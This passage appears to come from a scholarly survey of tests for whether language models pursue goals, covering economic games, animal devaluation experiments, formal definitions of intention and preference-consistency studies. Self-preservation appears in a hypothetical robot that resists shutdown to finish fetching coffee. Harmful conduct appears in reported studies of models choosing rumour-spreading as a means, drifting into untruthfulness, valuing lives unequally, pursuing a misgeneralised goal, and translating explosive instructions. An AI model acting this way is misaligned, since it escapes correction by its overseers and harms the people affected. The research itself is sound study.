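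Mei and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, compared early versions of ChatGPT with tens of thousands of people in games of this kind. GPT-4 opened the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating about nine times in ten, while people did so less than half the time. Its choices across the games fitted the hypothesis that it was maximising

b × (own payoff) + (1 − b) × (partner's payoff)

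with b close to one half, as if it cared about the two players equally. This is a neat description, but training a chatbot to sound considerate could produce the same choices.

Results from the ultimatum game need cautious interpretation. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the older ChatGPT model offered more as proposer after playing the responder, while GPT-4 asked for less as responder after playing the proposer. They take this as a sign that the models can use game theory to deal with other agents. But playing the other role first doesn't change the payoffs. A person might learn from it what a responder would accept, but a model might also just be influenced by the earlier text in the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest testing whether strategies stay the same when the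 wording changes.

Akata and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), had GPT-4 and other models play many two-player games for ten rounds each. GPT-4 did well when it only had to look after its own interests. In the prisoner's dilemma, if its partner defected once and then cooperated, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game. It did so even when the researchers changed the wording and the payoffs. But when they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating. This sensible response to new information suggests that GPT-4 was doing more than following a fixed rule of never forgiving.

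GPT-4 did worse in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. A fair solution is to take turns. When its partner alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite and so earned nothing in every second round. It could predict the partner's next choice when asked, but it began to alternate only once the researchers told it to make that prediction before choosing. People also coordinated better with GPT-4 when it was prompted this way. Like the models that Gu and colleagues tested with short stories, GPT-4 had the information but did not use it unprompted. This counts against goal-directed rationality in GPT-4, though not necessarily in later models, which learn to reason before they answer.

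Another way to test a strategy is to keep the payoffs the same but present the game as a different situation. Lorè and Heydari (2024) did this with several games, describing them as, for instance, a business deal or a meeting between heads of state. GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on the story. GPT-4's choices depended more on the payoffs, though the story still affected them. A player that cares only about its score should ignore the story, but people respond to it too, and someone might reasonably treat a friend differently from a rival firm.

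Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, along with well-known fixed strategies such as copying the opponent's last move. They varied the probability that a match would end after each round from one tournament to another, which should matter to any player who wants points.

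Take the usual payoffs: 3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a player who defects against a cooperator. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. If the match continues with probability δ after each round, the expected totals are

- 3 / (1 − δ) for always cooperating, and
- 5 + δ / (1 − δ) for always defecting.

Cooperating earns more than defecting when δ, the chance that the match continues after each round, is above one half. If the match has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round (δ = 0.9), cooperation earns 30 points on average and defection 14. If it has a 75 per cent chance of ending (δ = 0.25), cooperation earns 4 and defection about 5.3.

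Google's Gemini models behaved roughly as this calculation implies they should. In the tournament where matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, they almost stopped cooperating. OpenAI's models went on cooperating nearly all the time and did badly. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation after a defection. Gemini's shift is good evidence that its choices depend on the points they will earn. OpenAI's steadiness is harder to interpret, because a model that didn't understand the odds would behave like one that valued cooperation for its own sake. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the random endings make memorised answers less useful. This is true of memorised sequences of moves, but many textbooks explain that cooperation depends on how likely the players are to meet again, and a model could apply that lesson without wanting points.

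These contests favour models that calculate well, whereas social deduction games depend more on hiding one's own goals and detecting those of other players. In February 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, added poker and the party game Werewolf to Game Arena, where language models play each other. Werewolf is played entirely through conversation. A few players secretly belong to a pack of werewolves, and the rest are villagers who try to identify them and vote them out.

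A model that accuses an innocent player when it is a werewolf, and defends the same player when it is a villager, is adapting its words to its assigned side. This is better evidence of goal-directedness than a convincing lie alone, because it links the lie to what the lie would achieve. But the rules still supply the side, and the model could be imitating the many Werewolf transcripts online in which people do the same. One test would be to change the rules so that a certain player wins by being voted out. A model pursuing victory should then try to look guilty when given that role. Some popular versions of the game already have such a role, so an experimenter would have to invent a less familiar one.

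## Experiments that change what an action would achieve

To test whether an action is aimed at a goal, researchers can change what the action would achieve and see whether the behavior changes. In Werewolf, for example, they can rewrite the rules so that a player wins when the others vote him out, which makes looking guilty useful. Psychologists have run similar tests on animals for more than forty years, altering either the result of an action or how much the animal wants that result. Researchers now run these counterfactual tests on game programs and language models, and some have based a definition of intention on them.

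### Rats, levers and sugar

A hungry rat that presses a lever for sugar pellets may be pressing to get the pellets, or out of habit because pressing has produced pellets before. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how Adams and Dickinson separated these explanations in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then repeatedly gave some of them an injection that made them ill after they ate the pellets. These rats came to eat fewer pellets. Other rats received the pellets and the injections at separate times. When all the rats got the lever back, those that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others.

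The lever delivered nothing during this final test, so the rats could not learn by pressing it that it now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are unpleasant. Rats acting purely from habit would have kept pressing as before. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

A common version uses two rewards. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes it, an animal learns, for example, to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it have as much as it wants of one reward. If the animal now neglects only the action that earns that reward, tiredness or a general loss of appetite cannot explain the change.

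Experimenters can also leave the reward as attractive as ever and break its link with the action. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the usual measure of that link:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a rat has a 50 per cent chance of a pellet in any minute when it presses the lever, and no chance otherwise. ΔP, the difference between the two chances, is 0.5. If the experimenter adds free pellets so that the rat has the same 50 per cent chance without pressing, ΔP falls to zero. Pressing is still followed by a pellet as often as before, but it no longer makes a pellet more likely. In *Controlling one's world*, marmosets learned two actions that earned different juices, and they worked less at an action once they could get its juice free. An animal that acted only because juice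 excited it would have had no reason to slow down.

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that an animal's behaviour counts as intentional action only if it meets two criteria. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarises them. The belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, which experimenters can test by breaking the link between the two. The desire criterion requires evidence that the animal wants the outcome, which they can test by devaluing the outcome.

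Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails this kind of test. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that has learned that a small light signals food, and pecks at the light. The experimenter then cancels the food whenever the pigeon pecks. The pigeon gradually stops pecking, so the light signals food again and the pecking resumes. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. If the pigeon pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, the meals it got by holding back should have taught it to keep holding back, but they started it pecking again.

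Failing a test is weaker evidence than this example suggests. Heyes and Dickinson point out that rats trained while hungry do not adjust to being thirsty until they have tasted the rewards while thirsty. An experimenter who skipped the tasting would wrongly conclude that the rats had no goal. *Hierarchical Action Control*, which defines goal-directed action by sensitivity to both kinds of change, likewise warns that showing an action is a habit is not straightforward.

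Passing such a test can also be misleading. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. They made half the rats ill straight after a session with the sugar and the rest six hours later, which was too late for the rats to develop an aversion to it. The next day, the rats that had been made ill straight away performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, rats reduced the first action only if they had tasted the sugar again after the illness. Balleine and colleagues think the last action before a reward depends partly on a simpler process, in which cues close to the reward become more or less attractive. The earlier action is therefore more informative, because it depends on what the rat has learned about the sugar's value by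 tasting it. The early steps of a long task may likewise give better evidence of a language agent's goal.

### Habit and planning in machines

The program that learned to open a door to get a coin shows how devaluation would affect a machine. After long training, its estimate for taking the coin is 10 points and its estimate for opening the door is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now suppose that taking the coin loses 10 points instead. A model-free program still uses its stored estimate of 9 and opens the door. When it takes the coin, its estimate for doing so moves halfway to −10, from 10 to 0. The next time it opens the door, its estimate for that action falls to 4.5, so it may well open it again. A model-based program must first learn the coin's new value, as the rats had to by tasting the sugar, but it then predicts the loss and leaves the door shut.

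In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published the two-step task, which distinguishes these kinds of learning without spoiling a reward. A player chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a green screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue one 30 per cent of the time, and B does the reverse. On the second screen the player chooses again and may win money, with odds that change slowly. Suppose she picks A, reaches the blue screen despite the odds, and wins. A simple model-free learner would favour A, since A came before the win. A learner that knew these probabilities would switch to B, which leads to the blue screen more often. People's choices reflected a mixture of the two.

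In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind reported giving a version of the task to a neural network with a memory for recent events. They trained the network by a model-free method and then froze its weights. It kept adjusting to wins and losses, and it responded to unlikely turns as a model-based learner would. Training had shaped how the network's activations changed from one trial to the next, and these changes worked as a second, faster kind of learning. So a model-free training method does not show that the trained system acts from habit. This matters for language models, which developers often train by model-free reinforcement learning.

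But the network's choices do not prove that it looks ahead. In 2015, Thomas Akam and colleagues showed that strategies without any planning can produce the same pattern in some versions of the task. A network could learn the rule "after a win on the blue screen, choose B" and follow it out of habit, without planning. To rule this out, an experimenter could swap the usual destinations of A and B, tell or show the player that they have changed, and check the first choice the player makes afterwards.

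Butlin counts model-free learners as agents, and his argument does not require them to pass devaluation tests immediately, because the consequences of their actions can keep changing what they do. The program at the door fails the test at first but would stop opening the door after enough bad coins. A program trained only to copy it would keep opening the door unless its trainers supplied new moves to copy. Reversing the reward and letting both programs continue to learn would therefore reveal a difference that their earlier play did not show. Butlin's stronger notion, action for reasons, fits the immediate test better, because a program that searches ahead can respond to a new consequence before experiencing it.

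Most language models do not change their weights while people use them, so they can adapt only to the text in their context. Experimenters can still test them by telling them what has changed, as they often do with people. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants tilt a vending machine left or right to get two different products. The experimenters then tell them that one product is worth fewer credits and let them go on tilting without seeing what comes out. A language agent could take the same test with two tools. To pass, it would have to change which tool it used. Describing the change correctly would not be enough, because GPT-4 could predict that its partner in the battle of the sexes would alternate and still fail to act on the prediction.

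### Burning a garage for the insurance

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses these ideas to define the intention with which an agent acts. An agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, someone who waters her plants to make them grow would have no reason to water them if they were going to grow anyway.

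In their main example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose the insurance pays $50,000, the garage is worth $20,000 to him, and he would give $5,000 to spare the car. The table shows how he would fare under each action if the experimenter could fix one outcome in advance.

| What is fixed | Bob lights the fire | Bob leaves the garage alone |
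|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25,000 | $0 |
| He gets the insurance payment anyway | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Alice's car burns anyway | $25,000 | −$5,000 |

If the payment were guaranteed, Bob would do better to leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the payment. If the car's destruction were guaranteed, he would still prefer to light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. He did intend the garage to burn, because if lightning were about to set it on fire, he could collect the same $25,000 without lighting it himself. The definition therefore covers means as well as ends. By the same reasoning, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can finish fetching coffee intends to stay on.

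People often act for several reasons at once, which complicates the test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe a man named Louis who plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. He gains 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and the other way round, so the simple test implies that he intended neither death. The remedy is to fix both deaths together. Now he has no reason to plant the bomb, and fixing either death alone would not have been enough, so he intended both. Requiring the smallest set of outcomes that removes the reason keeps out side effects, such as damage to the table. Ward and colleagues adopt this remedy. In their formal version, an agent following policy π intended a set of outcomes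 Y if, for some alternative policy π′,

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as π would have left it

and no smaller set would do.

The two definitions differ over which outcome an agent intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first ask which variables the agent meant to affect, then take the best result it thought possible. This works for a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation. She meant to affect whether the patient lived, and survival was the best possible result, so she did not intend the death. Ward and colleagues object that the definition fails for a program that recommends videos and gains utility when people watch. Users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which gives the program its highest utility, though it cannot cause this. On the earlier definition, the program intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Ward and colleagues instead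 fix outcomes separately for each set of circumstances, so an agent cannot intend what it believes it cannot influence.

Under both definitions, what someone intended depends on which alternative action the investigator compares against and how the investigator describes the outcomes. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, and turns down another that pays the same and would please his parents. Compared with having no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. Now suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting a man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the investigator treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, the person who diverted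 the trolley intended the collision but not the death. If the investigator treats them as one event, that person intended the death. A tester who asks whether a language model intended to mislead a user or only to reassure him has to make the same two choices.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from criminal law and lists what an algorithm needs in order to intend anything. It must be able to choose between actions, predict their results with its own causal model, plan, and prefer some states of the world to others. Ashton allows that model-free programs plan implicitly, because their reward estimates carry information about how desirable later states are. An intended result must be foreseeable but need not be likely, so an assassin who takes a very long shot and hits has still killed on purpose.

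Ashton's account of intent treats side effects differently from the other definitions. A man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that their deaths are virtually certain if the bomb explodes. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and it can be enough for murder. By this standard, Bob obliquely intended to destroy the car. Ashton thinks algorithms are most likely to do harm through side effects, so courts have good reason to care about them. But a definition that excludes side effects is more useful for finding evidence of goals, because it separates what a system pursues from what it merely lets happen. One clause of Ashton's definition of direct intent blurs this distinction by counting a foreseeable result as directly intended if some other action would have been less likely to cause it. Taken literally, this means Bob directly intended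 the loss of the car, since leaving the garage alone would have spared it.

### Guaranteeing the outcome for a language model

We cannot look up a language model's utilities the way we can stipulate Bob's, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition. Under this version, a system intended an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is guaranteed whatever it does. They prove that this agrees with the original definition if the system acts optimally under every such change and switches policy only when it strictly gains. They argue that GPT-4 came close enough to meeting these conditions, since it adapted to many kinds of task. This assessment is generous, because GPT-4's choices in economic games shifted with the story around the payoffs.

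In the best-known demonstration, a user tells GPT-4 that he may be having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 advises him to chew an aspirin if he is not allergic to it. By the behavioural definition, this change in advice shows that GPT-4 had intended him to get medical help.

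Another demonstration comes close to devaluation. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" once. When asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit and invited the user to guess. If the user had already suggested a banana, getting them to say the word again would achieve nothing, and GPT-4 just agreed that it was a good choice. If the user suggested an apple, GPT-4 kept steering towards bananas. This control shows that GPT-4 was not just reacting to any mention of fruit. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 aimed for "monkey" first and then for "banana".

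The method gave a misleading result in a third case. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. It could help to add a control prompt that names C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name would be enough to explain the change. The ambulance case needs a similar check, such as adding that a neighbour is on the way.

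Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, scaled the method up to 669 multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4. In one, a user is struggling to save money, and the model chooses from two helpful suggestions, one neutral one and two unhelpful ones. If it picks making a budget, which is one of the helpful suggestions, the researchers ask again and add that the user has already made one. The model scores if it now picks the other helpful suggestion or the neutral one. About half the questions test harmlessness in the same way. A model that chose at random would score 16 per cent (2/5 × 2/5). The researchers also tried giving the models worked examples first.

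| Model | Helpful, no examples | Harmless, no examples | Helpful, two examples | Harmless, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 19% | 71% | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B (chat) | 83% | 78% | 81% | 79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85% | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x22B (chat) | 92% | 94% | 97% | 98% |

Without examples, GPT-3.5 did about as well as chance, while the largest models of 2024 were close to perfect. GPT-3.5 did much better after two examples, but this is weaker evidence of intention because each example contained both questions and the desired answers, which showed the model the change of answer that was supposed to reveal an intention. The scores without examples are better evidence, but a model could achieve them by learning that people do not advise someone to do what that person has just reported doing.

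Ward, Yang and colleagues also tested whether models would use harmful means to reach a goal, in 915 scenarios. In one, the model has to help a user get a better job by advising him either to talk about his ambitions or to spread rumours about his boss. A second version adds that the boss's job is the only suitable one. The model scores if it recommends talking about ambitions in the first version and spreading rumours in the second. Random choice would score 25 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27, Claude 3 Opus 29 and GPT-3.5 38, while the Llama models scored between 0 and 21. The researchers conclude that none of the models consistently intended to use unethical means.

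GPT-4 scored near chance but was not choosing at random. It picked the decent option first in 82 per cent of the scenarios, then switched to the harmful one in about a third of those cases (27 out of 82). In the rest, it may have failed to recognise what the goal now required, or recognised it and refused. A person can want a promotion and still refuse to slander her boss to get it. Low scores here are therefore weak evidence about whether a model has goals, though they are mildly reassuring about how it pursues them.

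A goal should also persist when the conversation changes. Ward, Yang and colleagues began conversations with a set of earlier answers and measured how the model continued. They call a trait stationary if it stays the same whatever came before, and reflective if it mirrors the earlier answers. GPT-4's harmfulness was roughly stationary, while that of an older model, davinci, followed the earlier answers. But after a long run of untruthful answers, GPT-4 became less truthful and the other models did not. The researchers suspect that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern. The role-play account predicts this behavior from a skilled performer. An intention found at the start of a conversation may therefore be gone by the end.

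### Consequences that no text describes

All these models learned from people who adapt to circumstances. A nurse on a telephone line stops urging a caller to ring for an ambulance once one is on its way, and a model that predicts her words will stop too, whether or not it wants the caller to get help. Heyes and Dickinson met the same difficulty with animals, because evolution has fitted animals to their surroundings and so their behaviour looks rational in natural situations even when there is no intention behind it. They concluded that intentional behaviour can be distinguished from behaviour that only looks rational only in situations where actions have unnatural consequences. For a language model, the natural situations are those that people have written about.

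The altered consequence therefore has to be new to the model. An experimenter could put a language agent in charge of an imaginary archive with invented commands. One command, "tarn", unlocks files that the agent needs for its task. After some practice, the agent learns in one version that the files are already unlocked, in another that "tarn" now locks them, and in a third that someone has repainted the archive. An agent that wants the files open should drop the command in the first two versions and keep it in the third. Because models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, the experimenter would repeat this with many invented archives and calculate

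P(change | the consequence changed) − P(change | something irrelevant changed)

A large difference would rule out remembered responses and mere sensitivity to wording. It would not rule out role play, since a model might work out what a character who needed the files would do. But the model would have to work this out correctly in many unfamiliar archives, and an interpretationist would then see little difference between it and an agent with the goal. The experiment would still give only a yes or no answer about one outcome, whereas measures such as maximum entropy goal-directedness are meant to give a degree of goal-directedness.

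Game programs that learn without human examples avoid the problem of imitation, and changing their setting can show which of two goals they learned. During training on the video game CoinRun, a program always found the coin at the far right of the level. Running to the coin and running to the end therefore earned the same reward, and watching the program play such levels couldn't show which it was doing. In a study published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. The program still dodged obstacles and enemies skilfully, but it ignored the coin and ran to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the program keeps its skill in the new setting but uses it to pursue the wrong goal.

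Ward and colleagues apply their test to this result. Putting the coin directly in front of the program almost guarantees that it gets the coin, yet it still heads for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there. They add that a complete test would also guarantee the coin together with other outcomes, in every combination, which is impractical. A program trained on levels with coins in many places collects a coin placed in front of it and no longer heads for the end, which is evidence that it was trying to get the coin.

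The experiment shows more clearly which goal the first program lacked than which goal it had. The program may have aimed at the end of the level, or it may only have learned a habit of running right and avoiding obstacles. The end was on the right in every level it had seen. Putting the end on the left would distinguish these explanations, provided the program could see where the end was.

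## Tests of consistent preferences and stable goals

A goal should persist through distraction, rewording and a change of means. Someone hurrying to catch a train still wants to catch it if a friend phones her, if the timetable gives the time as 17:00 instead of 5 p.m., or if the bus is late and she has to take a taxi. If a system's choices change whenever the wording does, a goal ascribed to it in one conversation will not help predict its choices in the next. Researchers have therefore asked language models to make thousands of choices and checked whether these were consistent with one another.

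### Choices that contradict each other

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could lose money through a series of trades. Starting with C, she would pay a little to swap it for B, pay again to swap B for A, and pay a third time to get C back.

Economists often infer preferences from what people choose when they could have chosen something else. They call these revealed preferences, as opposed to stated preferences, which people report. Suppose a program buys apples and bananas. When apples cost $1 and bananas $2, it buys 2 apples and 3 bananas for $8, although 4 apples and 1 banana would have cost only $6. When the prices are reversed, it buys 4 apples and 1 banana for $9, although 2 apples and 3 bananas would have cost $7. Each purchase reveals a preference for the basket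 it bought over the other, so the two preferences contradict each other. No utility function that depends only on the fruit and rises with more of it can explain both purchases.

Economists also measure how serious such contradictions are. This one disappears if we assume the program had just under 7/9 of its money to spend each time, because it then couldn't have afforded the $7 basket in the second case. The program therefore scores 7/9, or about 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency.

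In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues used this approach to test GPT-3.5, which divided budgets in tasks about risk, delay, sharing with another person, and food. Its choices were largely consistent, more so than those of people who did similar tasks, but the consistency depended on how the researchers worded the options. Consistency is weak evidence of a goal, because a program that always spent half its money on each good would get a perfect score.

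### Utility engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They put each question repeatedly and in both orders, then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the numbers that best fitted the formula

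P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. Suppose a car has an average utility of 1.0 and a parrot 0.4, each with a variance of 0.18. The difference of 0.6 divided by √0.36 is 1, so the model should choose the car about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted the formula better. The largest model's preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin flips. GPT-4o's rankings also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions in the middle of a software task.

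Two of the experiments test goals more directly. In one, the researchers described situations that made a good outcome more or less likely, such as working hard for a promotion. Larger models tended to value these situations by their likely outcomes, but this pattern broke down when the stated probabilities were unrealistic, such as when hard work made promotion less likely. In the other, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

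Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that, if asked directly, it might deny valuing people from one country more than people from another.

### Order, neutrality and degree

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' preferences could depend heavily on the format of the question. They gave five models survey questions and reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. They also asked GPT-4o to compare lives in eleven countries. It produced a ranking, as before, when it had to favour one side, but it answered "no preference" for every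 pair when it was allowed to.

A forced choice can therefore make indifference look like a preference. But if GPT-4o had been guessing, its forced choices should not have formed a ranking. A model trained to sound fair might also say "no preference" even if nationality affected its other decisions. According to the forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, other models also valued groups unequally in forced choices, ranking atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

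Mazeika and colleagues interpret some order effects as a model's way of expressing indifference. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. Yet it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in either order. But a weak preference combined with a habit of answering "A" would produce the same pattern.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models prefer an outcome more strongly when it has more of what makes it desirable. If a model prefers a small cut in pollution to a new library, it should also prefer a large cut to the library. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote seven versions of each from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and 30 unrelated outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved. On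 average, models passed 59.5 per cent of comparisons. The table shows the pass rates for models tested both with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

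Reasoning usually made the models more consistent. Larger models were not always more consistent, as the largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the middle one. The test is strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 8 per cent chance of going the wrong way, about 61 per cent of comparisons would pass. Most of the models' preferences moved in the right direction overall. The failures are still real contradictions, because the same models picked the better version about 97 per cent of the time when they compared two directly.

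The contradictions were most common for religion and personal freedom, and least common for outcomes about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. If so, a model could also get consistent preferences from that data, by learning what people typically prefer, without having goals of its own. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans which of two lives they would rather have. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

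### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Even perfect consistency would not show that a system has a goal, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. If we assign a utility of 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else, the system has maximised its utility. This works for a coin-flipper or a stone. It also works for the program that bought fruit, if we say that it wanted bananas on the first day and apples on the second. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this argument in 2018 to deny that coherence implies goal-directed behaviour.

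One reply, much like Dennett's about the lectern, is that a utility function should count only if it is simple and predicts new choices. Mazeika and colleagues used two numbers for each of 500 outcomes to describe choices among the 124,750 possible pairs. They tested the fit on choices they had held back, a test that random behaviour would have failed.

But the reply sets the standard too low if the new choices are only more questions of the same kind. A program that always picks the alphabetically earlier option has perfectly transitive preferences, and a very simple utility function predicts all its choices, yet it has no goal concerning the alphabet. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that models sorted names alphabetically almost perfectly in a control task. A preference looks more like a goal if it also predicts what a system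 does when the system could bring about the preferred outcome by means other than answering such questions.

Slama and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether models' preferences predict their behaviour. They used five models and 72 entities to which people might donate. The models' preferences closely predicted their donation advice, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but this is weak evidence of a goal, because asking where someone should donate is close to asking which entity is better. The models also refused more often to advise on entities they ranked low. When a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for an entity, the results were mixed, and even a model that did better for its favourites improved by less than one percentage point. On longer tasks with tools, the researchers found no effect, although they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

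Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models their preferred outcomes as rewards for good work. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-back choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

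The models could have done better work, because judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. The models may not have believed that a sponsor would pay, but they did not ignore the prize altogether, because harmful prizes made their work worse. The most natural reading is that the rankings describe how models answer comparisons, not which outcomes they will work to bring about. This may not hold for the most advanced models, which Zhou and Ackerman did not test.

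Preferences inferred from decisions better predict other decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They then worked out how bad each outcome would have to be for the decisions to be rational. For example, if a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and we ignore the option to defer, a rational doctor diagnoses the disease whenever its probability p is above one in five. Above that point, the expected harm of ruling it out, 4p, is greater than the expected harm of diagnosing it, 1 − p.

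The fitted costs matched between 61 and 82 per cent of the models' ordinary decisions. Some of these matches are weak evidence, because several models almost always deferred in some tasks. The costs also helped predict how much the models' decisions would improve when the researchers told them which costs to use, with a correlation of 0.56. This is better evidence, and it gives some support to describing the models as pursuing medical aims, at least within one kind of task.

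Preferences inferred from one kind of task may not predict a model's choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences fitted to models' answers with their choices in the last round of games, when they have no future rounds to consider. The fitted preferences mispredicted the models' own earnings more consistently than they mispredicted other results. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple games but earned more for themselves when the researchers hid the social setting.

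### Role play

In 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds offered an explanation for such shifts. On their role-play account, the conversation so far determines which characters a chatbot might be playing. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A person who says she has thought of an object has normally settled on one, but a chatbot that says so may not have. If the user asks it to generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well.

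In Bratman's terms, this chatbot has not committed to anything. A reasoning model could do better by writing down an object before the first question, if the software keeps that text available to it. The game therefore shows how a conversation can lack commitment, but not that a language model can never commit.

Role play explains why telling a model that it is "world-class" improved its writing in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, even though the task and the prize stayed the same. But the model could still have some goals. Shanahan and his colleagues deny that a language model has a true voice of its own behind the characters it plays, so they need another answer to the objection in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that something has to keep playing the character.

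### Many agents or one

The instability objection is that a system whose behaviour shifts with small changes in wording is not pursuing a unified goal by different means. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires, and suggest two replies.

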